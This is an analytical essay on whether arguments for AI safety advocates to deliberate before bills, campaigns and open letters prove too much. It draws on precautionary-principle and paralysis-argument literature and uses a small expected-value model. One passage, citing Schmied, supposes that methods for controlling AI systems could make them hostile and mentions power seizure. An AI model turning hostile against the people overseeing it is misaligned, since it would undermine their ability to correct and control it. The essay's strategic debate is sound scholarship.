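# Does the case for deliberating before high-profile AI safety action prove too much?

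## What is the argument for deliberating before high-profile AI safety action?

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. Its researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, how to tell when they don't, and what rules companies and governments should follow. Its advocates work to get such rules adopted by drafting bills, briefing lawmakers, collecting signatures for open letters and running public campaigns.

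Research and advocacy draw on the same small pool of people and money, so deciding which should come first also means deciding which gets the next grant or hire. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field has the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 400 in total in 2022. These counts are rough, partly guesswork from organisations' team pages, and the groups that McAleese labels as advocacy employ only about 80 of the 1,100. Someone who spends a year lobbying for a bill can't spend it running experiments, and a funder with a fixed budget faces the same choice with every grant. Budgets have grown. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders, was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on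 Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, but that total also covers causes such as global health and animal welfare.

Some people in AI safety think research should come before any high-profile action. A *high-profile action* is one that outsiders notice and attribute to the AI safety field, such as a bill, an open letter, a campaign or a new institution. *Deliberation* is research, consultation and debate about strategy before anyone makes such a public or political commitment. According to the *asymmetric-harm argument*, deliberation should come first because a premature high-profile action can do more harm than waiting, and more lasting harm. Critics answer that the same reasoning would have ruled out every safety initiative that mattered, and therefore proves too much.

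No single text contains the whole argument. The following version is a reconstruction from several writers, none of whom set it out in steps:

1. Early errors persist. Laws, institutions, public impressions and even vocabulary are hard to change once they exist, a tendency known as path dependence.
2. A visible error damages the whole field. Outsiders who see one badly judged bill or campaign think less of everyone they associate with AI safety.
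3. Waiting loses little. Most chances to act will still be there later, and research in the meantime will improve the action.
4. So deliberation should come before high-profile action.

The argument is that a bad move made now does lasting harm, while postponing a good move loses only time. If delay did serious harm, the conclusion would not follow, however long the effects of errors lasted. Yet the premise that waiting does little harm is the one proponents have defended least.

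### Flynn's case for waiting

Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) states this reasoning unusually explicitly. Flynn recruited staff for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, and managed its AI strategy programme, though the post gave only personal views. Its intended readers were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The movement has supplied many of AI safety's staff and donors.

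Flynn thought people in the field did not yet know what to ask for, because its big questions were tangled together. A plan for preventing an AI arms race, for example, depends on how fast the technology will develop and how many countries or companies will lead it, and nobody had settled views on either. Flynn used the term "disentanglement research" for separating such problems into questions that lawyers, economists or political scientists could study with their usual methods. Very few people seemed able to do it, and Flynn thought most concrete policy work would have to wait until they made progress.

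Flynn then described, and agreed with, a "wide consensus in the community" that it was important not to act or propose concrete policy prematurely, apart from a few robust recommendations. Flynn did not think anyone could yet say with confidence, for example, whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should face strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for AI accidents.

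This uncertainty became a case for holding back because of path dependence. Flynn argued that a group that has just lobbied successfully for a law will find it difficult to pass the exact opposite, and that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Flynn also didn't trust ordinary rules of thumb to resolve the uncertainty. In an endnote, Flynn recalled hearing at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, antitrust law, government regulation and drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good. Flynn found all of this very counter-intuitive, and stressed that people had offered these arguments tentatively, to explore the possibilities. The arguments illustrate *sign uncertainty*, which means not knowing whether an action's overall effect is good or bad. On this view, the right approach to most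 AI policy questions was to wait until the overall strategic picture was clear, and then push for whatever would work best.

Flynn made exceptions for three robust recommendations to governments, "or maybe four": funding safety research, committing to a principle of the common good, avoiding arms races and, tentatively, funding joint international research projects in neutral countries. Some people who read drafts objected even to this list. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that there are many imaginable ways to avoid an arms race, that nobody knew which was best, and that big new projects might leak information and politicise the issue. Apart from research funding, the exceptions were broad aims that gave a legislature little to enact.

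Meanwhile, Flynn's post encouraged people to build skills and take up influential positions, especially in the US federal government, because the window for a large mobilisation might turn out to be very narrow. That worry is in tension with the premise that waiting loses little. Flynn's answer was that people already in the right jobs could move quickly once the research had shown them what to do.

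The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", without explanation, so it is good evidence of what a well-connected insider thought in 2017 but may not reflect what Flynn thinks today. The consensus is also only one person's report, and no survey supports it. Still, a commenter called klevanoff, who objected that other actors would gain ground while the cautious waited, also assumed the consensus existed and asked only that people question it more.

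### How one project can harm a whole field

Flynn said little about how one group's mistake would hurt everybody else. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, covers this much more fully. According to the guide, the harm from failure is limited in some fields. A novelist whom nobody will publish, for example, has only wasted some time. In what 80,000 Hours calls fragile fields, the harm has no such limit, because a failed project can set back other people's work.

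On this account, a field is more fragile if it has no established reputation or direction, if feedback is too poor to show people whether they are succeeding, or if experts disagree so much that outsiders judge the problem by the people working on it. Sensitive information adds to the danger, as do opponents who could use a mistake to discredit everyone in the field. Unexpected success also makes a field more fragile, because a random shock to something going unusually well is more likely to hurt than help. 80,000 Hours considers global health relatively safe but thinks AI policy and strategy "might be the very riskiest" area it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is legitimate, success is hard to measure, and a key goal is to coordinate groups with conflicting interests.

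The guide sets out six ways of doing accidental harm.

| Way of doing harm | How it happens | Illustration from 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement or lack of expertise | A newcomer makes a mistake that a more competent person would have foreseen | Ignaz Semmelweis found in 1847 that handwashing saved patients, but fell out with colleagues, who abandoned the practice for decades |
| Reputational harm | Outsiders hold one failure against the whole field | The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive had professed effective altruism |
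| Resource diversion | A useful project takes money, staff or attention from a better one | A donation that would otherwise have gone to a more effective charity |
| Locking in poor choices | An early decision sets a direction that the field cannot easily leave | 80,000 Hours publicised "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) and could not shake off the association |
| Crowding out | An announcement discourages others from trying the same thing | 80,000 Hours' own plan to research careers delayed similar projects |
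| Other coordination problems | Each new entrant costs the others time and trust | Peers who must keep a growing group in step |

Reputational harm and lock-in are the harms that match the asymmetric-harm argument most closely. 80,000 Hours says that bigger and higher-profile failures do more damage, and that even mediocre work can lower a small field's standing if it is very visible. The other harms on the list don't depend on publicity. An obscure research group can still hire people who would have done more good elsewhere, or keep a better group from forming. The evidence for all this is only a set of plausible mechanisms and anecdotes, several of the anecdotes from 80,000 Hours' own history. The charity concedes the underlying difficulty that nobody can see how the alternative choices would have turned out.

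One of 80,000 Hours' biggest concerns was also that its advice would discourage valuable projects. It expected that cautious people, "the folks who least need this advice", would be the most likely to take it to heart. It warned that perfectionism can be a mistake too, as can leaving a gap open in the hope that somebody better will come along. The amount of caution it recommends therefore depends on the stakes. Someone who runs a few events at a university does not need much vetting, while someone who advocates a major change in government policy does. It recommends that people generally work in an area for one to three years before they lead anything high-stakes, though an emergency such as COVID-19 can justify exceptions. If only one of several options might have a very bad result, the simplest course is to drop it. If most of the promising options might, 80,000 Hours offers no formula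 and recommends more careful reasoning.

### Is there a real asymmetry?

None of this shows that the harms outweigh the benefits. If early choices persist, good ones do too, and a well-judged campaign may raise a field's reputation rather than lower it. The argument needs a further reason to expect the bad outcomes to be larger or more likely than the good ones.

One possible reason to deliberate first is that some projects may do extreme harm. Effective altruists commonly believe that the value of charitable projects has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for much of the good that anyone does. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the usual grounds for this belief also support a heavy tail of harm, where the worst projects do orders of magnitude more harm than merely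 ineffective ones. A project could do such harm by crowding out a better one. Suppose someone takes on a goal of enormous value that a more competent person would otherwise have noticed and taken on. If the attempt fails, the loss is as large as the success would have been.

Kokotajlo and Oprea infer that nobody can judge a class of projects by its best members, or even by its typical ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns, 98 do one unit of good each, one does 100 units of good, and one does 300 units of harm. Although 99 of the campaigns help, all 100 together leave the world 102 units worse off.

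The argument that both tails are heavy is a strong reason to take disasters seriously. It is a weaker reason to wait, because it doesn't show that the harmful tail is heavier. It does make it more valuable to find out, before acting, whether an action is likely to turn out very well or very badly. Whether that justifies a delay depends on how long it takes to find out and what happens in the meantime. Kokotajlo and Oprea themselves observe that preventing somebody else's disastrous project would be an enormously good deed. The chance to do so may not last.

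A different reason has to do with choosing among options. People estimate the value of several plans and pick the one that looks best, but a plan can look best because it is good or because they have overestimated it, so the winner usually disappoints. 80,000 Hours describes this as regression to the mean. Imagine five possible campaigns, each of which would in fact do one unit of harm, and an organisation whose estimates are off by −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2. It sees values of −3, −2, −1, 0 and +1, launches the last campaign in good faith, and does harm. (The unilateralist's curse, the tendency of a harmful initiative to go ahead when any one of several well-meaning people can start it alone, is the same error spread across people.)

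The natural remedy is to lower the estimated value of whichever option ranks highest, even if that option is waiting. The bias is probably larger for novel and ambitious actions, because their effects are harder to estimate than those of carrying on as before. This is a reason to discount their estimated value, but a sufficiently good action will still rank highest after the discount.

The third consideration, that a young field is easy to damage, comes closest to a real asymmetry. 80,000 Hours argues that single actions can change a field's whole direction while it is small. Most people will only ever give the field a little attention, so their first impression lasts, and journalists build on what earlier journalists wrote. It is also easier to make enemies in AI than in global health, according to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and works at the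 AI company Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he said that almost everyone agrees fewer children should die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI some coalition wants the exact opposite of whatever a person is trying to do.

But 80,000 Hours says that lock-in is not a very big concern in larger, well-established fields, and by McAleese's count the AI safety field nearly tripled in size in three years. The lock-in argument applies less well to a field of more than a thousand people than it did to the handful Flynn was recruiting in 2017, even if many outsiders still question the field's legitimacy.

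### The harms people fear now

Elias Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, lists the dangers that seemed most serious in June 2026. Bad regulation could make matters worse, and activism could turn the public against AI safety. Governance work could raise the risk of conflict between great powers, concentrate power in too few hands, or spread it to people who would misuse it. Technical success could also do harm, because if humans keep control of AI, the wrong humans may use it to seize power, and if AI systems can themselves be harmed, methods for controlling them may harm them or make them hostile. Weak safety work may give companies a false sense of security, and a larger and more professional field may lose its integrity. Safety work can also speed up AI development, and Schmied thinks it already has, by contributing to the founding of DeepMind,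 OpenAI and Anthropic.

Schmied puts the chance that the field has been net positive at about 60%, but admits that this number could easily move. Schmied's main list leaves out the danger that failed predictions of doom would damage the field's credibility, which is nearly the premise that a visible error harms everyone. Schmied considered this danger but judged that it was not a major factor, since many safety people are no longer so openly confident of doom.

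Karnofsky is less optimistic that safety work does more good than harm. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a well-defined AI safety project could be 60% likely to help, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered "Worse than 51/49", at least for anyone hoping to improve the very long-run future, but said 60 to 40 was more reasonable for effects over a few decades. The example was alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A promising technique might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or persuade them that the problem was closer to solved than it was. Anthony DiGiovanni, who compiled such remarks in *Quotes*, goes further, doubting that anyone can weigh these effects precisely enough to call an intervention good or bad in expectation without an arbitrary judgement.

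Many of these fears apply to quiet technical research as much as to bills and campaigns. Uncertainty about whether an action will help or harm therefore cannot by itself explain why advocates should wait while researchers carry on. The case for treating them differently has to rest on the claims about persistence and visibility. Karnofsky accepts the uncertainty and works on AI safety anyway.

### A modest version and a strong one

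"Deliberate first" can mean two things. In the modest version, anyone planning a high-profile action should weigh the risk of lasting, field-wide damage, and weigh it more carefully as the stakes rise. 80,000 Hours holds essentially this position. Someone who accepts it could weigh the risk and still publish an open letter next week.

The strong version of the argument is that people should by default do nothing high-profile until the strategy is clear, apart from a short list of robust exceptions. Flynn recommended this for most AI policy questions in 2017. Under this default, even a bill that looks good would have to wait, because Flynn doubted that anyone's judgement about what looks good was reliable.

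Some people still gave the stronger sort of advice after Flynn's change of mind. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls that when the advocacy group ControlAI set out to talk to lawmakers about extinction risk and superintelligence, some people raised "downside risks" and recommended that it focus on current issues instead. Alfour thinks events have refuted them, since ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and 112 backed its campaign. Those numbers are good evidence that lawmakers would listen to such briefings, but weaker evidence that the briefings did no slow or delayed damage, which is the kind the asymmetric-harm argument concerns.

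The two versions also depend on different assumptions. The modest version requires only that some early errors last and spread, and the harm from delay can be weighed against other considerations. The strong version requires that waiting do little harm in nearly every case and that research provide the clarity that would end the wait. One of the first commenters on Flynn's post doubted that research would do so, writing that anticipating every pitfall of a policy might be no more feasible than anticipating every pitfall of an AI design, and that it might be better to start iterating and learn from the feedback.

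## What does it mean to say that this argument proves too much?

An argument proves too much if its reasoning, applied consistently, also leads to conclusions that are plainly false. Something must then be wrong with it, even if nobody can yet say what. People use the phrase for both the fallacy of making such an argument and the technique of showing that someone has made one, a distinction the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) draws in *Proving Too Much*.

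A well-known example comes from medieval theology. Anselm argued that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, that existing is greater than not existing, and that God therefore exists. Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Because no such island exists, Gaunilo could conclude that Anselm's argument contains a mistake without having to find it.

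The charge of proving too much leaves open what is wrong with the argument. Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* distinguishes three things critics can mean. The first is that the conclusion follows from the premises, but at least one premise is false. The second is that the premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The third is that the argument offers only partial support for its conclusion, and the absurd parallel shows that this support is too weak to settle the matter.

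The objection to deliberating first has the same form. The steps below are a reconstruction, not a quotation from any critic:

1. Take an initiative that was clearly worth launching when its sponsors launched it.
2. At the time, everything the asymmetric-harm argument relies on was also true of that initiative. Early errors would have persisted, a visible failure would have hurt the whole field, and waiting seemed to lose little.
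3. So the sponsors should have waited.
4. But they were right not to wait.
5. So the asymmetric-harm argument has a false premise, or its premises do not support its conclusion.

If the argument proves too much, the most likely fault is the premise that waiting loses little. But a critic could grant all the premises about harm and still object to the inference, because we can't tell how much good an initiative might do from the fact that errors last and spread. Saying only that the argument is inconclusive is a weaker objection, because people who hold the modest version, on which the risk of lasting damage is one thing to weigh among others, never thought it was conclusive.

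The fourth step needs the most evidence. Everyone agrees there is no perfect island, but people who disagree about AI strategy may also disagree about which past initiatives were worth launching.

### Three ways to reply

A defender can deny the parallel by arguing that the earlier initiative was easier to reverse than the one now under discussion, that fewer people would have noticed if it had failed, or that its sponsors had more credibility. Any of these would be a good reply, because the argument is about lasting and widely shared damage. Pointing out that the earlier initiative was about nuclear weapons, for example, would not be enough unless that changed how long the damage would last or how far it would spread.

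The second option is to accept the unwelcome conclusion that the earlier initiative should have waited too. This is consistent, but it becomes less believable the more obviously the initiative did good. Some people in AI safety would not find the conclusion very unwelcome. Schmied says that safety work helped to found AI companies, and anyone who regrets those companies may well wish that some of that work had waited.

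Finally, a defender can weaken the principle from "wait" to something like "wait if the harm would be hard to undo and delay would have few downsides". This avoids the false conclusions, but each added condition makes the principle less distinctive, and it may end up ruling out nothing that a sensible critic wanted to do.

### A model of acting and waiting

A small model shows how much depends on the cost of delay. It is new and deliberately crude, and neither side of the debate has proposed it. Suppose that an initiative is good with probability *p*, in which case it brings a benefit *B*. Otherwise it is bad and causes a loss *L*, though people can later undo a share *r* of that loss. The expected value of acting at once is

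*pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L*.

Now suppose that the sponsors wait, and that research in the meantime reveals whether the initiative is good or bad. If it is bad, they drop it. If it is good, they launch it late and keep a share *k* of the benefit. In both cases they pay a cost *C*, because other people act while they wait, perhaps by passing a worse law. The expected value of waiting is

*pkB* − *C*.

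Waiting is therefore better than acting whenever

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L* > *p*(1 − *k*)*B* + *C*.

The left side is the expected harm that waiting avoids. The right side is the loss from delay, made up of the benefit missed by launching good initiatives late and the ground lost to others.

Suppose an initiative has a 60% chance of being good, with a benefit of 100 if it is good and an irreversible loss of 200 if it is not. A delayed launch keeps 80% of the benefit, and nobody else acts in the meantime. In symbols, *p* = 0.6, *B* = 100, *L* = 200, *r* = 0, *k* = 0.8 and *C* = 0. Acting now has an expected value of 60 − 80 = −20, while waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 48. The asymmetric-harm argument is right in this case, even though the initiative will probably do good and delay would lose a fifth of its benefit.

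If waiting has no downside, so that *k* = 1 and *C* = 0, the right side of the inequality is zero. Waiting is then better than acting for every initiative that might be harmful and is not fully reversible, however small the danger and however large the benefit. For example, if an initiative has a 99% chance of gaining 1,000,000 and a 1% chance of losing 1, acting is worth 989,999.99 and waiting is worth 990,000, so the sponsors should wait. The critics' charge is that anyone who assumes delay has no downside will recommend it whenever success is not certain.

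In the model, the research succeeds and the good initiatives eventually go ahead, so a recommendation to wait only delays them. It becomes a ban if the research never quite finishes. Suppose a year's research raises the probability of a good outcome from 60% to 90%, and another year would raise it further without the delay doing any harm. The same comparison then favours waiting another year, and it keeps doing so until no doubt is left.

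The result changes once delay does harm. The table keeps the benefit at 100 and the irreversible loss at 200, and varies the other numbers.

| Chance of being good (*p*) | Share of benefit kept (*k*) | Cost of others acting (*C*) | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | −20 | 48 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 90 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 70 | 72 | Wait, narrowly |
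| 0.9 | 0.8 | 30 | 70 | 42 | Act |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 70 | −20 | −22 | Act, narrowly |

In the last row, acting does harm on average but is still slightly better than waiting, because others would do so much damage in the meantime. (Giving up altogether would leave the field to them and cost the full 70.)

The model's assumption that research settles the question favors waiting. If the research taught the sponsors nothing, launching the initiative in the third row late would be worth only 72 − 20 = 52, while acting at once would have been worth 70. AI strategy research may not settle much. In a November 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Rob Wiblin said that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, and that discussion had not led them to agree. Research into narrower questions, such as how a particular committee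 would receive a particular bill, might settle more.

### Does the argument also condemn deliberation?

Strategy research can backfire too, for instance by persuading a whole field to adopt the wrong plan. Technical research can backfire even when it succeeds. Wei Dai, whom *Quotes* also excerpts, argues that company leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem. Solving the problems leaders understand may therefore bring the release forward and leave less time to solve the problems they don't understand.

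Karnofsky gives a very general version of this worry in remarks to 80,000 Hours, published in October 2025. Karnofsky thinks people will always tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and that as they learn more of the relevant considerations, the chance that an action does good will look more and more like "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount. One reason is that most actions that affect policy either centralise power over AI or spread it out, and either could turn out badly. Karnofsky adds that most work on AI, including alignment research, affects policy in some way, since policymakers respond to how solvable the problem looks.

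If this is right, a rule against doing anything until we know whether it would do more good than harm would also forbid the research meant to find that out, so the strong version of "deliberate first" needs some other support.

Karnofsky's view raises another problem for the case for deliberation. In the model, all the value of waiting comes from learning whether the initiative is good, but Karnofsky expects further thought to move the probability towards one half, where it is least informative. Suppose that an initiative has a 51% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 49% chance of an irreversible loss of 100. Acting is worth 2. If the sponsors can never learn more about which outcome to expect, they should go ahead without further study. If the possible loss were 200, acting would be worth −47, and they should give up. When research can't reduce deep uncertainty, the sponsors should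 therefore act or give up, depending on the stakes, rather than wait.

But Karnofsky's near-even odds are about the very long-run future. People who deliberate can still find out whether a bill has a loophole or whether its sponsor is about to lose an election. Someone who cares about the next ten years could have good reason to wait for that kind of information.

Advocates who wait leave options with other people, who may use them badly, so waiting is not neutral even if, as a defender might say, it keeps options open. Karnofsky makes a similar point about policy, warning that giving a government the option to go one way or the other is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power or what they will do with it. That warning was about new government powers rather than advocates who hold back, so it applies here only in part.

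Wiblin raised a different difficulty. If every project is close to a coin toss, it seems odd that doubling the whole field's work would have only a 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed that the chance would probably be higher, because noise falls as the number of projects grows. For example, if 1,100 independent projects each had a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, the total would be positive about three times in four. High-profile actions are probably less independent. If one failed campaign makes lawmakers distrust the next, the errors add up instead of cancelling out, so having many projects is less reassuring for public advocacy than for unrelated experiments.

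Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied more directly to general doubt in an online exchange with another effective altruist. He argued that a firefighter pointing a hose at a burning wall doesn't stop to worry that anything might happen if the wall gets wet. If a project has a clear, specific and strong benefit, Byrnes would abandon it only for a comparably clear, specific and strong danger. He thinks people still have to try hard to think of such dangers, but he doesn't count the mere possibility that something might go wrong as one of them.

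The other person accepted the principle but doubted that AI safety was much like firefighting. In this field the dangers are often as specific as the benefits, because reducing the risk of one kind of catastrophe can increase the risk of another. Byrnes thought that most technical research did not involve such trade-offs, but would not have been surprised if governance projects involved them much more often.

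That concession matters a great deal here because bills and campaigns are mostly governance projects. Byrnes's test allows a lot of research, including most unpublished strategy research, but it allows a bill only after someone has looked for specific ways the bill could backfire and found none as serious as the problem it addresses. This takes some deliberation, but the deliberation has a definite task, and the burden is on objectors to name a danger.

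A defender can also say that deliberation's mistakes are smaller and easier to correct. Throwing away a mistaken memo is easy, but repealing a mistaken law may take years. This is a good defense of writing a memo, but it is less convincing as a defense of a norm that a whole field should wait, because nobody can get the lost years back.

### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers had a similar dispute about environmental regulation. Under the precautionary principle, regulators should act against possible harms before anyone has proved them. Its strong form calls for strict rules as soon as a danger to people or nature is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is thin and the rules are expensive. Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and not regulating both create risks.

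Sunstein gives many examples in which the precautionary principle forbids the precaution as well as the original danger. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but keeps useful ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. A stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water might save from about five to more than a hundred lives a year, but the expense could close local water systems and send people to private wells with even more arsenic.

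Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they neglect the wider effects of an intervention. The same habits could distort judgements about AI advocacy. People can see a bill that fails embarrassingly, and opponents will bring it up for years, but there is no such record of a good law that nobody proposed.

Sunstein objects that the strong principle gives no guidance, since it forbids everything. The objection to the asymmetric-harm argument is slightly different. If we assume waiting has no downside, the argument clearly supports waiting, and critics object that this is sometimes plainly wrong. The argument runs into Sunstein's problem only when its defenders admit that waiting can also do lasting harm, because the reason for caution then counts against both choices.

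The asymmetric-harm argument can also be narrower than the strong precautionary principle, which Sunstein attacked. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains that the strong principle reverses the burden of proof and is not limited to threats of serious or irreversible damage. The asymmetric-harm argument is based on the fear that early errors will persist, so a defender can apply it only to damage that is hard to undo.

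Sunstein accepts the weak form of the principle, which is only that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a danger. This is a truism, but a useful one when somebody demands proof before spending any money on a risk. Sunstein adds that people can repair the strong form too, but that the more they repair it, the more it resembles ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this the dilemma objection (the weak form of the principle is trivial and the strong form is incoherent) and tries to find a position in between. Steel rejects ignoring any danger that falls below a fixed standard of evidence, because the harmful effects of the precaution may also meet that standard, and the principle would again recommend both taking the precaution and not taking it. Steel instead requires consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that justifies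 a precaution must not also condemn it. Among the precautions that pass, people should choose the less costly.

Steel's test is helpful for AI strategy, although Steel wrote about the environment. The rule "postpone any step that might do lasting harm" fails the test if postponement might also do lasting harm, because the rule then counts against postponing too. A rule that can pass is "postpone a step if there is specific evidence that it would do lasting harm, and no comparable evidence against postponing it". This rule is not trivial, because it would stop some bills and allow others, and it is fairly close to Byrnes's position. But it can't support a general default of waiting, since somebody has to compare the evidence on both sides each time.

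### The paralysis argument

The second philosophical parallel is about ordinary morality. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) starts from the observation that trivial actions have enormous consequences. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. Even a tiny delay can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. That person's actions will cause some deaths and prevent others, and nobody can predict which.

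Many people believe that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for helping or the reasons against allowing a similar harm. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of magic dice. Rolling them either saves a life or kills somebody, depending on whether the total is below average, and whoever rolls them also wins a dollar. On the ordinary view, nobody should roll, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. But driving to the supermarket is a similar gamble, so this view seems to imply that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd and treat it as a reason to doubt the beliefs that led to it.

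The paralysis argument is meant to prove too much. It resembles the case for waiting in that a bias against harmful action leads to inaction, but the bias has a different source. In the paralysis argument, the bias is moral. Causing a death counts for more than preventing one, even if the possible deaths and rescues are exactly equal, so traffic data could not refute the argument. The asymmetric-harm argument relies instead on a factual claim, that a premature bill is likely to do more damage, or longer-lasting damage, than a delay. Evidence about bills and delays could show that claim to be false.

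The paralysis argument and the case for deliberating first also differ in whether research could help. A driver will never find out which distant deaths a shopping trip caused, so postponing the trip for more research would be pointless. The case for deliberating first depends on the hope that research will improve the decision. Without that hope, it starts to look like the paralysis argument, and waiting amounts to doing nothing.

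Someone could combine the two asymmetries. An advocate who thinks it worse to cause a bad law than to let one pass will give extra weight to *L* in the model, and will sometimes wait when a purely impartial calculation would favour acting. But the advocate would also have to believe that waiting merely allows what happens next, which is disputed even for a person who sits completely still. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes the objection that voluntary paralysis does not fully escape the causal chains that run into the far future. MacAskill and Mogensen are sceptical of this objection, but an organisation that waits has a weaker claim to be merely allowing what happens than a motionless person does, because it continues to hire people, publish research and advise others to hold back.

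MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred way to avoid paralysis is to accept a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long-term future. People would then aim at long-run benefits instead of trying to avoid every long-run harm. Many people who work on AI safety already have that aim, but they would still need some confidence that their actions serve it, and given Karnofsky's odds, they would have very little.

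### Is it reasonable to prefer the status quo?

Both parallels make the preference for inaction look like a mistake, but Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defends that preference in some cases. Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test to detect the irrational kind. Under this test, someone who opposes a change in one direction should consider a change in the opposite direction. If that also looks bad, they should explain why the present level is best.

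Someone who opposes more high-profile action on AI safety could apply this test by asking whether the field should do less of it than it does now. If they answer no, they need to explain why the present amount is about right. Nebel lists several explanations that often work. Change can have drawbacks of its own, the alternatives may be uncertain when the present situation is satisfactory, and reconsidering everything takes effort. The first two resemble what defenders of deliberation say about bills that are hard to repeal and have unknown effects.

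Nebel also draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Book of Job, for example, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more, but the new children don't make up for the loss. Similarly, an AI safety organisation trusted by officials in both parties may reasonably refuse to gamble that trust on a campaign that is expected to win slightly more than it risks.

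This justifies some extra caution, but not a general rule. Nebel says the reason to preserve existing things is not absolute, and doesn't support the status quo when keeping to it would destroy something valuable. That exception could be large for AI. If advocates are right that AI threatens existing people and institutions, Cohen's principle gives them a reason to campaign for a law as well as a reason to protect the reputation they would risk by campaigning.

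## Would the reasoning have ruled out the safety initiatives of the past?

One way to find out whether a rule proves too much is to *backtest* it, which means asking whether following it in past cases would have made things better. Three Oxford researchers weren't confident that their own cautious rule would pass such a test.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) used a simple model to explain the unilateralist's curse. Under their remedy, the principle of conformity, anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so. One way to comply is to imagine a majority vote among everyone who could take the step, and to go ahead only if the vote would pass. But they conceded it was "not at all clear" that the effects would have been good overall if everyone had followed this principle. Mavericks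 and dissidents started much of what people now regard as progress, often while most of their contemporaries disapproved.

The principle of conformity is about who should decide, while the asymmetric-harm argument is about when to act. An action can satisfy one and not the other, since a person can deliberate for years and then act alone, or a group can agree to act hastily. Still, both rules discourage novel and controversial actions, so past cases that count against one may well count against the other.

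### The Pentagon Papers

The main example that Bostrom and colleagues give is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most of the people with clearance to read the papers presumably thought that a leak would do no good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, the papers would have stayed secret, which many people would now consider a bad result. (Ellsberg did not act in haste. He had copied the papers by 1969 and offered them to senators before newspapers printed them.)

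Bostrom and colleagues offer three replies. One is that people may remember lone initiatives that went well more than those that went badly, perhaps because the successes were "more extreme but less frequent". This is a good reason to distrust a list of remembered successes, but it doesn't show that the principle would have helped. Suppose that, of 100 bold initiatives, 10 each did 20 units of good and the other 90 each did one unit of harm. A rule that stopped all of them would have prevented 90 harmful initiatives but still left the world 110 units worse off. If each failure had done three units of harm, the same rule would have left the world 70 units better off, and somebody who remembers only the ten successes couldn't tell which case was the real one.

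Another reply is to ask a wider group. If outsiders would have voted for the leak, the principle allows it. But outsiders could not have judged documents they had never seen, and anyone who knows how a case turned out can choose a group that would have voted the right way.

Finally, past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. If scholars were much too afraid of authority, a tendency to act alone would have moved them closer to the right amount of boldness. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists have lost much of this deference since the Enlightenment, so the curse may be more dangerous now. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the old pressures remain, including conformity, tribal loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things.

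This last reply implies that the value of extra caution depends on how cautious people already are. If Flynn was right that AI safety had a wide consensus against premature action in 2017, the field was already very cautious, and more caution could have made it too timid.

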